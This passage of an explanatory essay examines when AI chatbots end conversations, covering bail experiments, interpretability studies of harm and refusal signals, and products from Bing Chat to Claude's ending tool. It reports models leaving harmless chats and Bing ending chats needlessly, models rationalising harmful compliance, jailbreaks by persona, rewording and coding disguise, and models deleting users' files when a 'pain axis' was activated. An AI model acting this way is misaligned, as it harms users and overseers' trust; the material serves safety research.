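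More of the usual safety training would probably not change this. That training rewards the model for declining individual requests, so adding more of it would likely produce more refusals, some of them mistaken. To train a model to end conversations at the right moment, a developer would have to include conversations where ending was right and reward the model for doing so.

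## Noticing and acting: what models do when given a way to leave

A model that complies with a harmful request should show some sign of having noticed something wrong if helpfulness pressure matters, and no sign if poor detection is the whole problem. Researchers have looked for such signs in what models do when offered a way to leave and in the numbers they compute while producing a reply.

### Three exits

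Ensign and colleagues ran the main study of exits in August 2025. They were partly interested in model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. One of the three researchers, Kyle Fish, works at Anthropic. The team gave models a way to leave in three forms: a tool the model could call, a code word it could write anywhere in its reply, and a question after its reply asking whether it wanted to leave. They deleted that question and the model's answer before continuing the conversation.

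The model could use the tool or the code word if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". The question was presented as a well-being check, and the model could leave if it felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, or for any other reason. The model was never asked whether the user was hostile. It was also told in all three cases that its choice would not affect the conversation, so it could take the exit in cases where it would never cut off a real person.

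### Leaving real conversations

To estimate how often models leave ordinary chats, Ensign and colleagues used a quarter of the roughly 410,000 English conversations in WildChat, along with ShareGPT, a set of about 95,000 chats that ChatGPT users had shared. They tested three models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and GLM-4 with 32 billion. At each user message, the model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, with the option to leave. A conversation counted as a bail if the model left at any point.

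The models left between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, the exit it was given and the dataset. The researchers think these rates are too high.

The earlier replies in each transcript came from a different model, usually GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which may have affected how often models left. To measure the effect, Ensign and colleagues put replies from those two models into test conversations and asked other models whether they wanted to leave. The other models left more often than they did after their own replies, in some cases about four times as often. GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, which explains part of the increase, but GPT-3.5's replies were varied and had a similar effect. Ensign and colleagues don't have a good explanation for this.

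A model may choose to leave because it misunderstood the well-being check. Qwen preferred leaving to continuing in 8,319 WildChat contexts, but 1,852 of these cases (22 percent) were misunderstandings. After a user has asked for ten translations in a row, for example, the model may treat the check as the eleventh text to translate. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the document, the model may mistake the check for the document.

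Reducing the 32 percent rate by 22 percent of its value and dividing by four gives about 6 percent. Ensign and colleagues give a corrected range of 0.06 to 7 percent. The range is rough because the factor of four is the largest they saw and the 22 percent comes from one model and one kind of exit.

### BailBench

Real chats were a poor basis for comparing many models, because a few odd subjects dominated the bails. The bails included 3,614 conversations about sexual and similar material and 728, probably all from one user, about fish dying from farts. So the researchers sorted Qwen's bails into categories, added categories of harmful request from an existing safety benchmark, and had a language model write ten prompts for each of the 163 categories. They checked the 1,630 prompts by hand and called the set BailBench. Each model answered each prompt ten times with each exit.

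The median bail rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open-weight models. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because 1,460 of the prompts, or 90 percent, concern harm. Even if every bail had come on a harmful prompt, the median model in each group would have bailed on fewer than 5 percent of those prompts. Ensign and colleagues deliberately made these prompts blatant, even "comically evil", so the models are very unlikely to have stayed because they missed the harm. The models also had a way to leave, so they can't have stayed for lack of one.

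BailBench conversations consist of a single request, so a model that has just refused it has little reason to leave. Staying therefore doesn't establish that the model's threshold for leaving is faulty. Cases where the refusal fails are more informative.

### When a jailbreak removes the refusal

Ensign and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, by placing known jailbreaks, together with a reply in which the model agreed to them, before the BailBench prompts. Refusals fell, at least for the jailbreaks that worked, while bailing rose. These models bailed without refusing in 0 to 2 percent of cases when there was no jailbreak, and in up to an estimated 34 percent when there was one.

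The models seem to have helped in many conversations that they would also have chosen to leave, as would be expected if the jailbreaks had mainly disabled refusal. If detection failure fully explained why these jailbreaks work, the models would have seen nothing wrong with the disguised requests and would have had no more reason to leave than before.

The 34 percent is an estimate because a model that takes an exit often writes nothing else. If the whole output is a tool call, there is no reply to classify as a refusal or as compliance. The researchers therefore measured two rates separately for each prompt. They ran the model without an exit to see how often it didn't refuse, and with an exit to see how often it bailed. Then they multiplied:

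P(bail and no refusal) ≈ P(bail) × P(no refusal),

and averaged the result over all the prompts.

The product is exact only if bailing and refusing are independent for a given prompt. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and bails half the time, the product is 25 percent. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the model bails only when it would have refused, to 50 percent, if it bails only when it would not have. The range narrows as refusals become rarer. With a 90 percent chance of no refusal and a 40 percent chance of bailing, the product is 36 percent and the true figure must be between 30 and 40 percent.

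The 34 percent average can't be entirely an artifact of multiplying the two rates. If the rates are as measured, models must bail without refusing at least 12 percent of the time. (For any prompt with product x, the true figure is at least (4x − 1)/3.) This assumes that offering an exit doesn't change how often the model refuses, which it might.

A related experiment gives less clear support for the same conclusion. It used three versions of Qwen3-8B from which other developers had largely removed the internal signal behind refusals. Bailing without refusing rose from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent in these versions, but only with some of the exits. With the question, two of the three versions bailed less than the original. Ensign and colleagues suspect that the removal also took out part of whatever drives bailing.

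### What else makes a model leave

Models often bail for reasons other than recognising hostility, so bailing alone is not good evidence that they have recognised it. Qwen left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes, and in one case wrote that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. It also left conversations written in capital letters and conversations about writer's block. Models also left when users asked for harmless role-play, or for something disgusting such as a scene with a six-month-old tuna sandwich. Ensign and colleagues call this overbail, and warn that a model that leaves conversations about normal bodily functions could make people ashamed of those functions.

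A model may also use an exit for something other than leaving. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, it sometimes called the tool to avoid answering an awkward question. When it had the real exit, it sometimes called it repeatedly, up to 15 times, and then did what the user had asked when the calls had no effect.

Hermes 3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, would leave almost any kind of conversation. On 59 neutral prompts, it left 59 percent of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11 percent of the time when it mentioned continuing first. This case is extreme, but the exit method affected every comparison. Models left substantially different sets of prompts depending on whether they were given the tool, the code word or the question. Rewording any one of these mostly changed how often a model left, not which prompts it left.

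Later work suggests that this instability is general. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes, including the freedom to exit a distressing interaction, using five prompt formats. Only 12.4 percent of the variance between models would hold if the format changed. The rest depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. A researcher would need about 38 formats to rank a model's preferences reliably.

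Jailbreaks are long, strange and often theatrical, so the two Qwen models may have left the jailbreak conversations because the text was odd rather than because the request was harmful. Models also left role-play that had no harmful aim, and Ensign and colleagues think this may be because models associate role-play with jailbreaks. A good check would be to put the same jailbreaks in front of harmless requests. If models left those just as often, the harm in the request would not explain why they left.

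Even if a model leaves because it has identified a jailbreak, detection failure would not fully explain why models stay in risky conversations. Such a model has noticed the user's attempt to defeat its safeguards, which is closer to noticing adversarial intent than recognizing a dangerous topic would be. The result would be irrelevant only if models left because of a general aversion to strange text. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, so it supports but doesn't prove the idea that models notice more than they act on.

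### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A more direct approach is to look inside the model, which computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined hidden states in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They recorded the hidden state at two points: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that tells the model it is its turn to reply. At each point they averaged the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless ones that it had accepted. This gave two reference points, μ(harmful) and μ(harmless). They scored any other instruction, with hidden state h, by which of the two it resembled more:

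s = cos(h, μ(harmful)) − cos(h, μ(harmless)).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a positive score means the instruction looks more like the harmful ones.

The model's mistakes are revealing because its response doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. The models thus held something like a judgement of the request and a separate decision about it, and the two could conflict.

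A correlation of this kind might be a by-product that the model never uses, so Zhao and colleagues tested what happened when they changed the hidden states. They asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. When they pushed the hidden states in the harmful direction, the model began to answer "Certainly". When they pushed in the direction associated with refusing, it generally kept answering "No". The first change altered the model's assessment of the instruction, while the second mainly made it say no.

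### How often recognition survives

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness score into a detector, and their results for it allow a rough division of the blame. The figures below all come from harmful requests that the model complied with. They give the percentage in which the score still marked the request as harmful:

| Model | Jailbreak by added nonsense text | Jailbreak by persuasion | Jailbreak by template | No jailbreak |
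|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 91 | 65 | 100 | 59 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 75 | 54 | 55 |

Where the number is high, the model complied despite an internal signal that the request was harmful, so a better detector would have helped little. Where it is low, the signal often failed. For persuasion attacks on Llama 2, it failed more often than not. Qwen2 also complied with many harmful requests that used no jailbreak, and in nearly half of those the score did not indicate harm. Both explanations therefore hold, in proportions that depend on the attack and the model.

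In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar division in newer models. They compared three families of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal remained active but was evidently too weak to make the model refuse. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals, and internally such requests looked much like innocent ones.

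They then measured the signals again while the model was writing its answer. For the persona and rewording attacks, both signals recovered strongly within the first 32 tokens. The model had not detected the harm in a reworded request, but a signal for harm appeared once it was producing the harmful content and was already committed to complying. For the disguised requests, the signal recovered only partly.

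Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models in which the two signals rise together. It is the nearest thing to a direct test of the theory that recognition exists but fails to produce action. If that theory is right, linking the signals should help against attacks that leave some recognition intact, and much less against attacks that leave none:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | after |
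|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of rewording attacks | 47% | 6% | 75% | 14% |
| Success of programming disguises | 35% | 29% | 42% | 34% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 11% | 3.5% | 9% | 2.6% |

The results fit the prediction, and also the earlier point that a lower threshold alone causes more false alarms. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left these models refusing 24 and 34 percent of the harmless prompts, whereas linking the signals reduced both kinds of error. The method included some ordinary refusal training, so the improvement can't all be credited to the link. In a much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, the success rate of the programming disguises fell from 69 to 24 percent, perhaps because a larger model recognises more of what the disguises hide.

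### Where the gap comes from

Helpfulness pressure would produce a gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but so could other causes. For example, safety training might never have taught the model to refuse requests in an unusual format, which is the second of the two failures that Wei et al. proposed.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what training changes. The study compared 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. All of them are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Weng and colleagues measured how well each component's output separated harmful from harmless prompts, and how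 much it shifted the model towards refusal words when the prompt was harmful.

Harmfulness was already readable before assistant training, mostly from attention, and training did not systematically make it more readable. Training did strengthen the MLPs' push towards refusing in all 18 pairs, and most of that push moved to the end of the network. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23 percent of the push before training and 64 percent after.

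This suggests that companies don't have to teach models to recognise harm from scratch, since reading about crime, war and poison in ordinary text seems to be enough. But it doesn't show that helpfulness training is at fault, because assistant training as a whole made these models more inclined to refuse. To show that rewards for helpfulness widen the gap, someone would have to train copies of one model with different amounts of these rewards and measure both signals in each copy. For now, we can only infer that helpfulness pressure overrode the model's recognition of harm.

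The link between recognizing harm and refusing also varies in strength between models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) artificially strengthened the recognition signal while models read ambiguous prompts. Qwen2.5 and Mistral readily adopted the harmful reading and refused in more than 93 percent of those cases. In a further stress test, even very large increases in the recognition signal produced no refusal when the components that carry the refusal signal were missing.

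### Recognition in the model's own words

In six Qwen reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning. The push towards refusing stayed weak until the answer began, then rose sharply, so a long chain of thought did not gradually build up a refusal.

Sometimes the conflict is explicit in the model's reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, clearly recognize that a request is harmful but still reason their way to complying. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning, has a category called intent rationalization, in which the model assumes the user means well and uses that assumption to justify complying. For example, a model might decide, without evidence, that a man asking about his former partner's email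 must be a security student.

Intent rationalization makes it harder to tell whether a model failed to detect hostile intent or gave in to helpfulness pressure. In the decision model, a system that rationalizes would assign a low probability to hostile intent, which would look like a detection failure. But the estimate is low because the system was already inclined to answer and its reasoning was fitted to that outcome. Telling it more about the signs of hostility might not help, since it could interpret those charitably too. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what determined the answer, so what looks like rationalization may sometimes be an ordinary misjudgement.

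### Whether the signal means what it seems to

The main doubt about this research is whether the signals represent harm at all. Many studies train a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, and find that it separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) repeated this and reported more than 98 percent accuracy on prompts like those used in training. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The probes had apparently learned surface patterns, such as the typical phrasing of harmful test prompts.

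The objection is strongest against results that rest on probes alone. These include part of Weng and colleagues' work and part of *SafeDepth* (2026), which detected harmful intent halfway through a network with an AUC of 0.946. Both studies also included interventions. *SafeDepth* found that changing a single later layer could reverse whether the final answer was safe, so detecting harmful intent midway did not determine the outcome. The objection is weaker against Zhao and colleagues' results, because pushing along their harmfulness direction changed the model's stated judgement. Their score also classed as harmless most of the harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, although those prompts contain words like "kill". They acknowledge that their detector can fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

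A second limit, more important for ending conversations, is that all these signals concern the harmfulness of a request rather than the intent of the person making it. A nurse and a poisoner who send identical words produce identical hidden states. The interpretability experiments also used mostly single requests, so they don't show whether a model keeps track of a user who has been refused five times, or whether it has an internal signal that the user will keep trying. Ensign and colleagues note that BailBench lacks persistent requests and abusive users.

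Ensign and colleagues found that models refused some requests without leaving the conversation, most reliably those involving immediate danger to other people, where staying might allow the model to dissuade the user. They found no clear relationship between how often a model refused BailBench prompts and how often it bailed, though their statistical tests were inconclusive. They also ask whether models have an internal signal for ending a conversation, but nobody in these studies located one.

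### How much applies to current models

There is less evidence about models closer to the ones most people use. Ensign and colleagues tested proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic on BailBench, but those were mid-2025 models, and the jailbreak experiment covered only the two small Qwen models. The interpretability results come from models with published parameters, the largest of which had about 70 billion. Chua and colleagues state that closed models remain untested because their method requires access to the parameters.

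There is some reason to expect that recognising and refusing are also separate in larger systems. Weng and colleagues found this separation across 18 pairs and three families, and Chua and colleagues found it in five families and at two very different sizes. But developers of frontier models use training methods and external classifiers that these open models lack. OpenAI's safe-completion training, for example, rewards partial answers, so a single scale from complying to refusing may not describe its models well.

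*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published assessments of Claude include when the model ends conversations. Those assessments are about welfare, not whether Claude recognised a hostile user and helped anyway. Independent measurement has also proved difficult. The 2026 study of measured preferences excluded Claude and two other models from its main analysis because too many of their responses could not be scored.

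Outsiders mostly have to rely on what current models write to judge what they notice. Claude Fable 5's replies to abusive users are one example of a model recognising abuse without ending the conversation, though the example covers only insults. A comparable test for harmful aims would give a frontier model a way to end the conversation while a polite user worked towards something dangerous, and compare how often it left with how often it complied.

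## Products that end conversations

Several companies have built products that can end a conversation, for different purposes. Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, could do so in 2023. Auren, a subscription app that runs on Claude and is meant to help with personal growth, can block users temporarily or permanently. Claude has a tool for ending conversations, and Anthropic also runs classifiers that stop individual requests. In the McGill audit, Meta AI's app often locked out the simulated users.

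| System | Who decides | Trigger | Warning | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | A classifier, or the model under instructions | Flagged content, conflict or adversarial behaviour | None mentioned | Start a new conversation |
| Auren | The model | For permanent blocks, mostly abuse or serious breaches of the terms | Shorter blocks usually come first | Wait, unless the block is permanent |
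| Claude's ending tool | The model | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, or the user asks | Explicit warning | Start a new chat or edit an earlier message |
| Claude's classifiers | A classifier | Text on a few restricted subjects | None, but a notice afterwards | Usually continue with a less capable model |
| Meta AI, 2026 | A classifier | In the audit, mostly harmless opening messages | None reported | Often wait 24 hours |

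### Bing Chat and the trouble with tension

Ensign and colleagues report that a classifier could end Bing Chat conversations. The chatbot's instructions also required it to end any conversation in which it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension" with the user, and to disengage gracefully when it detected adversarial behaviour. None of these measures was meant to protect the model's welfare.

Users complained that Bing ended chats too often, and one wrote on Microsoft's support forum that it kept happening for no reason. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. The complaints can't provide a false-alarm rate, since people whose chats continued normally had no reason to post.

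Because tone is a poor guide to intent, the instruction about tension would have produced many false alarms even if the model had followed it perfectly. Suppose that 5 percent of innocent conversations and 20 percent of hostile ones are tense, and that one conversation in 1,000 is hostile. A chatbot that ended every tense conversation would end about 250 innocent conversations for each hostile one, and would still miss 80 percent of the hostile ones.

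The instruction about adversarial behaviour was better targeted, but the model had to infer the user's intent to follow it. The instruction also didn't specify how sure the model should be before ending the conversation, or whether it should first refuse and try to redirect the user.

### Auren's timeouts

Auren's model can block a user from all their chats in the app, and it sets how long the block lasts. Blocks are longer for repeated or very serious offences and can become permanent. According to Ensign and colleagues, permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service, but their source is a March 2025 post about the product's testing, so ordinary use may differ.

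A timeout lets the system match its response to the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, two suspicious clues put the probability of hostile intent at 29 percent, and a third raised it to 89 percent. A system that could only end or continue the conversation had to treat both cases alike, but one with timeouts could pause the conversation for ten minutes at 29 percent and reserve the permanent block for 89 percent. A ten-minute pause harms an honest user much less than the loss of an account.

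The drawback is that Auren's model can impose what is nearly an account ban without the human review that usually precedes a ban at OpenAI. If the model misreads one conversation, it can lock the user out of all the others.

Ensign and colleagues suggest milder versions. A timeout could apply to one chat at first and extend to the account only if the behaviour continued. Alternatively, the model could be allowed not to reply. The chat would stay open, and the model could start answering again if the user calmed down or changed the subject. This would suit the man swearing at his spreadsheet, who may need time to calm down more than a new chat.

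### Claude's last resort

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending persistently harmful or abusive conversations. Ensign and colleagues list the instructions that accompanied it in July 2025. Claude should use the tool only after many attempts at redirection, and must give an explicit warning first. It must never use the tool when there may be a risk of self-harm, a mental health crisis or violence. Claude can also end a chat at the user's request, but must first check that the user understands this is permanent.

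When Claude ends a chat, the user sees a notice saying so, with buttons to start a new chat and give feedback. The user's other conversations are unaffected. Anthropic still lets users edit earlier messages because they might otherwise lose long conversations that mattered to them.

These rules make the tool hard to trigger, which may be why the attempt reported in The Decoder failed. The article doesn't say what the writer typed or how long he tried.

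Anthropic says it developed the tool mainly out of concern for potential AI welfare. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it studied how the model behaved when users sought harmful content, including sexual content involving minors and help with large-scale violence. It found that the model had a strong preference against harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress", and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. These behaviours appeared mainly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Anthropic remains highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and treats the tool as a precaution with little downside. It says the tool is also relevant to alignment and safeguards more broadly.

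A tool built for welfare responds to something that the earlier decision model left out. Let d be the harm, if any, that the model suffers by continuing. Subtracting d from the value of continuing makes ending better when

pL + d > (1 − p)(1 + c).

If the user is certainly not seeking harmful help, p is zero, and with c = 2 the chat should end only if d is more than 3. This condition could justify ending a chat with someone who has spent an hour abusing the model over an innocent task. If a user politely asks for help poisoning someone, d might be close to zero, and the case for ending the chat would again rest on p and L. In Anthropic's tests, apparent distress also occurred with harmful requests, which suggests that the two cases overlap. But a rule designed around d will end a different set of conversations from a rule designed to prevent misuse.

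The requirement that redirection must have failed also limits the tool's value against misuse, because Claude normally ends only chats in which it has been refusing successfully. If an attack works on the first attempt, Claude has refused nothing and has no reason to end the chat. A tool with Claude's rules would have come too late for the deepfake requests that ChatGPT's app granted almost at once in the McGill audit. At best, the tool could stop a user whom Claude has already refused several times from succeeding later, and only if he didn't start a new chat.

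Goa (2026) writes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that no figures on the use of Claude's tool for ending chats are public. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice it. Even a published count would be weak evidence about misuse, because a low count could mean that few users persist, that Claude fails to recognise those who do, or that its instructions require it to wait so long. To learn whether ending chats prevents misuse, Anthropic would have to compare what hostile users obtained with and without the tool, preferably with a lower threshold for using it.

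### The rule against cruelty

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule to go with the tool. Since 12 November, its *Usage Policy* has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The ban is one line in a list of cruel and psychologically harmful conduct that also includes harassing people and promoting self-harm. The policy itself does not define the behaviour or make any exceptions.

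The announcement, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, limits the rule to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. A novelist can therefore write a torture scene with Claude, and a programmer can swear at it when a build fails. The boundary is still vague, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* notes that the company has published no comprehensive definition of abuse.

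The words "no discernible purpose" exclude most of the users who pose a misuse risk. A man who keeps asking for help getting into his former partner's email has a purpose, and so does someone who insults Claude in the hope of wearing down its refusals. Other parts of the policy cover them by forbidding unauthorised access to accounts and systems, jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission, and returning through another account after a ban. The exemption for model testing applies to the rule on cruelty and does not permit jailbreaking.

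According to the announcement, Anthropic enforces the rule mainly through Claude's tool for ending conversations, which works on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. But the usage policy also applies to businesses and developers who use Claude through the API, and to their products' customers. The announcement mentions no such tool for them, so Anthropic may have to rely on its general sanctions, which range from warnings and limits on use to suspending or terminating access.

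Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) connects the timing of the ban to an "AI torture chamber", a project intended to make language models produce signs of suffering. The project drew a backlash, though Anthropic didn't mention it. It built on a September study in which researchers claimed to have found a "pain axis", an internal direction in models that they associated with pain. According to Hindustan Times, all 25 open-weight models in the study responded when the researchers activated it, and in some cases models deleted a user's files.

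Nautilus points out that such behaviour would make abuse a safety problem whether or not the models feel anything. A model that can leave a conversation might be less inclined to do something worse, which is a reason to provide an exit even if welfare is set aside. Ensign and colleagues speculate similarly. The September study supports this only weakly, because the researchers induced the state artificially, and insults from a user might not produce it.

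### Whether leaving is good for the model

The welfare case for letting Claude end conversations doesn't require much confidence that Claude has welfare. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare at the research organisation Eleos, argued for the feature in August 2025. Eleos' *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* defends the same position while expressing doubt that Claude is conscious. Eleos favours low-risk measures that take few resources, serve other purposes too, and keep options open as people learn more. If Claude turns out to feel nothing, the feature will only have ended a few abusive users' chats, which they could restart.

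Eleos was answering the writer Erik Hoel, who had argued that the tool rests on two mistakes: believing that current AI systems are conscious and trusting what they say about their experiences. Eleos largely agrees with Hoel about consciousness and warns against treating a chatbot's fluency as evidence of it, but still tentatively supports the tool. Its argument holds as long as the tool's downsides are small.

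In *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025), the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman argue that ending a conversation could do the model great harm. They begin with the question of who "Claude" is.

The name could refer to the model, which continues to exist regardless of who is using it, or to an instance, which begins when a user opens a conversation. They think an instance is the better candidate for having interests. Two instances running at once don't share information, can compete with each other, and can behave like quite different characters when given different prompts. So each instance, rather than the model, seems to have its own coherent set of beliefs and desires.

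According to a well-established theory of personal identity, someone continues to exist as long as their psychological states are sufficiently continuous. An instance of Claude usually has that continuity for one conversation. On this view, a paused chat is something like dreamless sleep, but the instance ends if nobody ever resumes the chat. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that Anthropic may have offered Claude a way to end its life while presenting it as a harmless exit. They object above all to the lack of informed consent. They also argue that editing an earlier message probably doesn't save the instance, just as few people would think they had survived if they were reset to their 2015 selves.

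The argument depends on several disputed premises. If it is right, users also end an instance whenever they abandon a chat for good, with or without a tool. Goldstein and Lederman accept this, and suggest that the total welfare of all instances may matter more than the survival of each one. They also allow that the end of a chat would be closer to sleep if companies kept the records and later continued the conversations. Their objection about consent is easier to meet, since Anthropic could explain to Claude that ending a chat might end the instance. Letting the model stay silent, as Ensign and colleagues suggest, would avoid the problem because the conversation could always resume.

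Other critics worry about people instead. According to Nautilus, the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that abusing chatbots is bad for the abuser's own psychology, but fears that Anthropic's rule could end up in training data and teach Claude to act as if it had moral standing. Such a model might resist human oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, makes a similar criticism of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended character. These objections apply more to the welfare justification than to the tool, because a company that let its model end conversations purely to prevent misuse wouldn't have to tell the model that it might be conscious.

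### Stopping the request and keeping the chat

Anthropic's classifiers directly target misuse, and they usually interrupt a request without ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that an early version, released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the classifiers blocked a message, the user could edit it or continue with the older Sonnet 4. They could also wrongly flag encoded data that had little to do with weapons, including the strings of characters that programmers use to identify versions of their code, because it resembled attempts to disguise a request.

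Newer models make the switch automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5:

| Subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive hacking | Switches to Opus 4.8 | Switches to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both legitimate and harmful uses | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Some specialised work on building advanced language models | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 |
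| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The user sees a notice, and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the less capable model unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Developers who use the API have to set up automatic switching themselves, so what happens after a block depends on how they built their application.

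These classifiers mostly judge the subject of a request and its potential for harm. They don't establish that the user is hostile, and Anthropic says in its usage policy that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. The security tester with a contract could easily trigger a block. Security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes, which supply some of the context that a single message lacks. Anthropic also says it considers signals of how trustworthy an account is.

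A switch, like a warning, can tolerate many more false alarms than an ending. Suppose that a weaker answer costs an honest user 0.1, and that switching prevents half of the 10 units of harm that a hostile user would otherwise do. Switching is then worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × 10 > (1 − p) × 0.1,

or when p is above about 2 percent. On the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for warnings and endings, the system could tolerate a false-alarm rate of nearly 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent at most for ending the chat. These costs are invented, and the benefit disappears if the weaker model can do the same harm, but they show why a company might switch models readily and close chats hardly ever.

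Anthropic accepts a considerable number of false alarms. It calls the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 intentionally broad and doesn't recommend those models for professional biology research. It tells people to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity, although the models can help with routine tasks in that field. Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything, but only in the categories where its false-alarm rates are lowest, and cybersecurity isn't among them. It doesn't give the rate for any category.

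### Other developers

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI now give their chatbots a tool like Claude's. The McGill audit recorded no blocked conversations in 60 each with ChatGPT and Gemini, but a feature that closed as many as 5 percent of such conversations could still have produced that result by chance. The audit didn't cover Microsoft's or xAI's chatbots. Ensign and colleagues took their description of Microsoft's classifier from a support article last updated in May 2024. Microsoft had already renamed Bing Chat to Copilot by then, so the classifier seems to have remained in use after the name change.

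## Whether ending a conversation stops a determined user

A user whose chat has ended can usually open another, which weakens the argument for ending a risky conversation instead of refusing and staying in it. The argument is that each attempt to get past a refusal has some chance of success, a determined user makes many attempts, and ending the conversation prevents the rest.

The McGill audit supports the first premise. Kireyev found that most messages sent after a refusal retry or escalate the request, which supports the second. The third premise holds only if the user stops trying when the chat ends.

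### Thirty attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 45 percent for 30 attempts. If the system ends the chat after three attempts and the user gives up, his chance is only about 6 percent. If he opens ten chats and makes three attempts in each, it is 45 percent again, because the formula depends on how many attempts he makes and not on how he divides them among chats.

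A provider could still prevent a good deal of harm if only some users gave up. With three attempts per chat and at most ten chats, the figures are:

| Share of users who give up each time a chat ends | Chance that a user eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 6% |

Some users also give up after an ordinary refusal, so ending the chat affects only those who would have kept going. These may well be the users most willing to start a new chat.

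The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. If a model always granted 2 percent of harmful requests and never granted the rest, 30 attempts at the same request would succeed no more often than one. Real chatbots fall between this case and full independence. In the McGill audit, the same aim sometimes failed on one run and succeeded on another, so trying again can work. A user can also learn from each refusal, which raises his chances on later attempts in the same chat or a new one.

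### Whether safeguards weaken as a chat grows

Ending a chat can hinder even a user who never gives up, if long chats are easier to break than short ones. Suppose each of the first ten attempts in a chat has a 1 percent chance of success, each of the next ten has a 2 percent chance, and each of the last ten has a 3 percent chance. A user who makes all 30 attempts in one chat has about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the system ends every chat after three attempts, each of the 30 attempts has only a 1 percent chance, and the user's overall chance falls to 26 percent.

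OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI has access to real conversations, so its statement carries some weight, but it did not say how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

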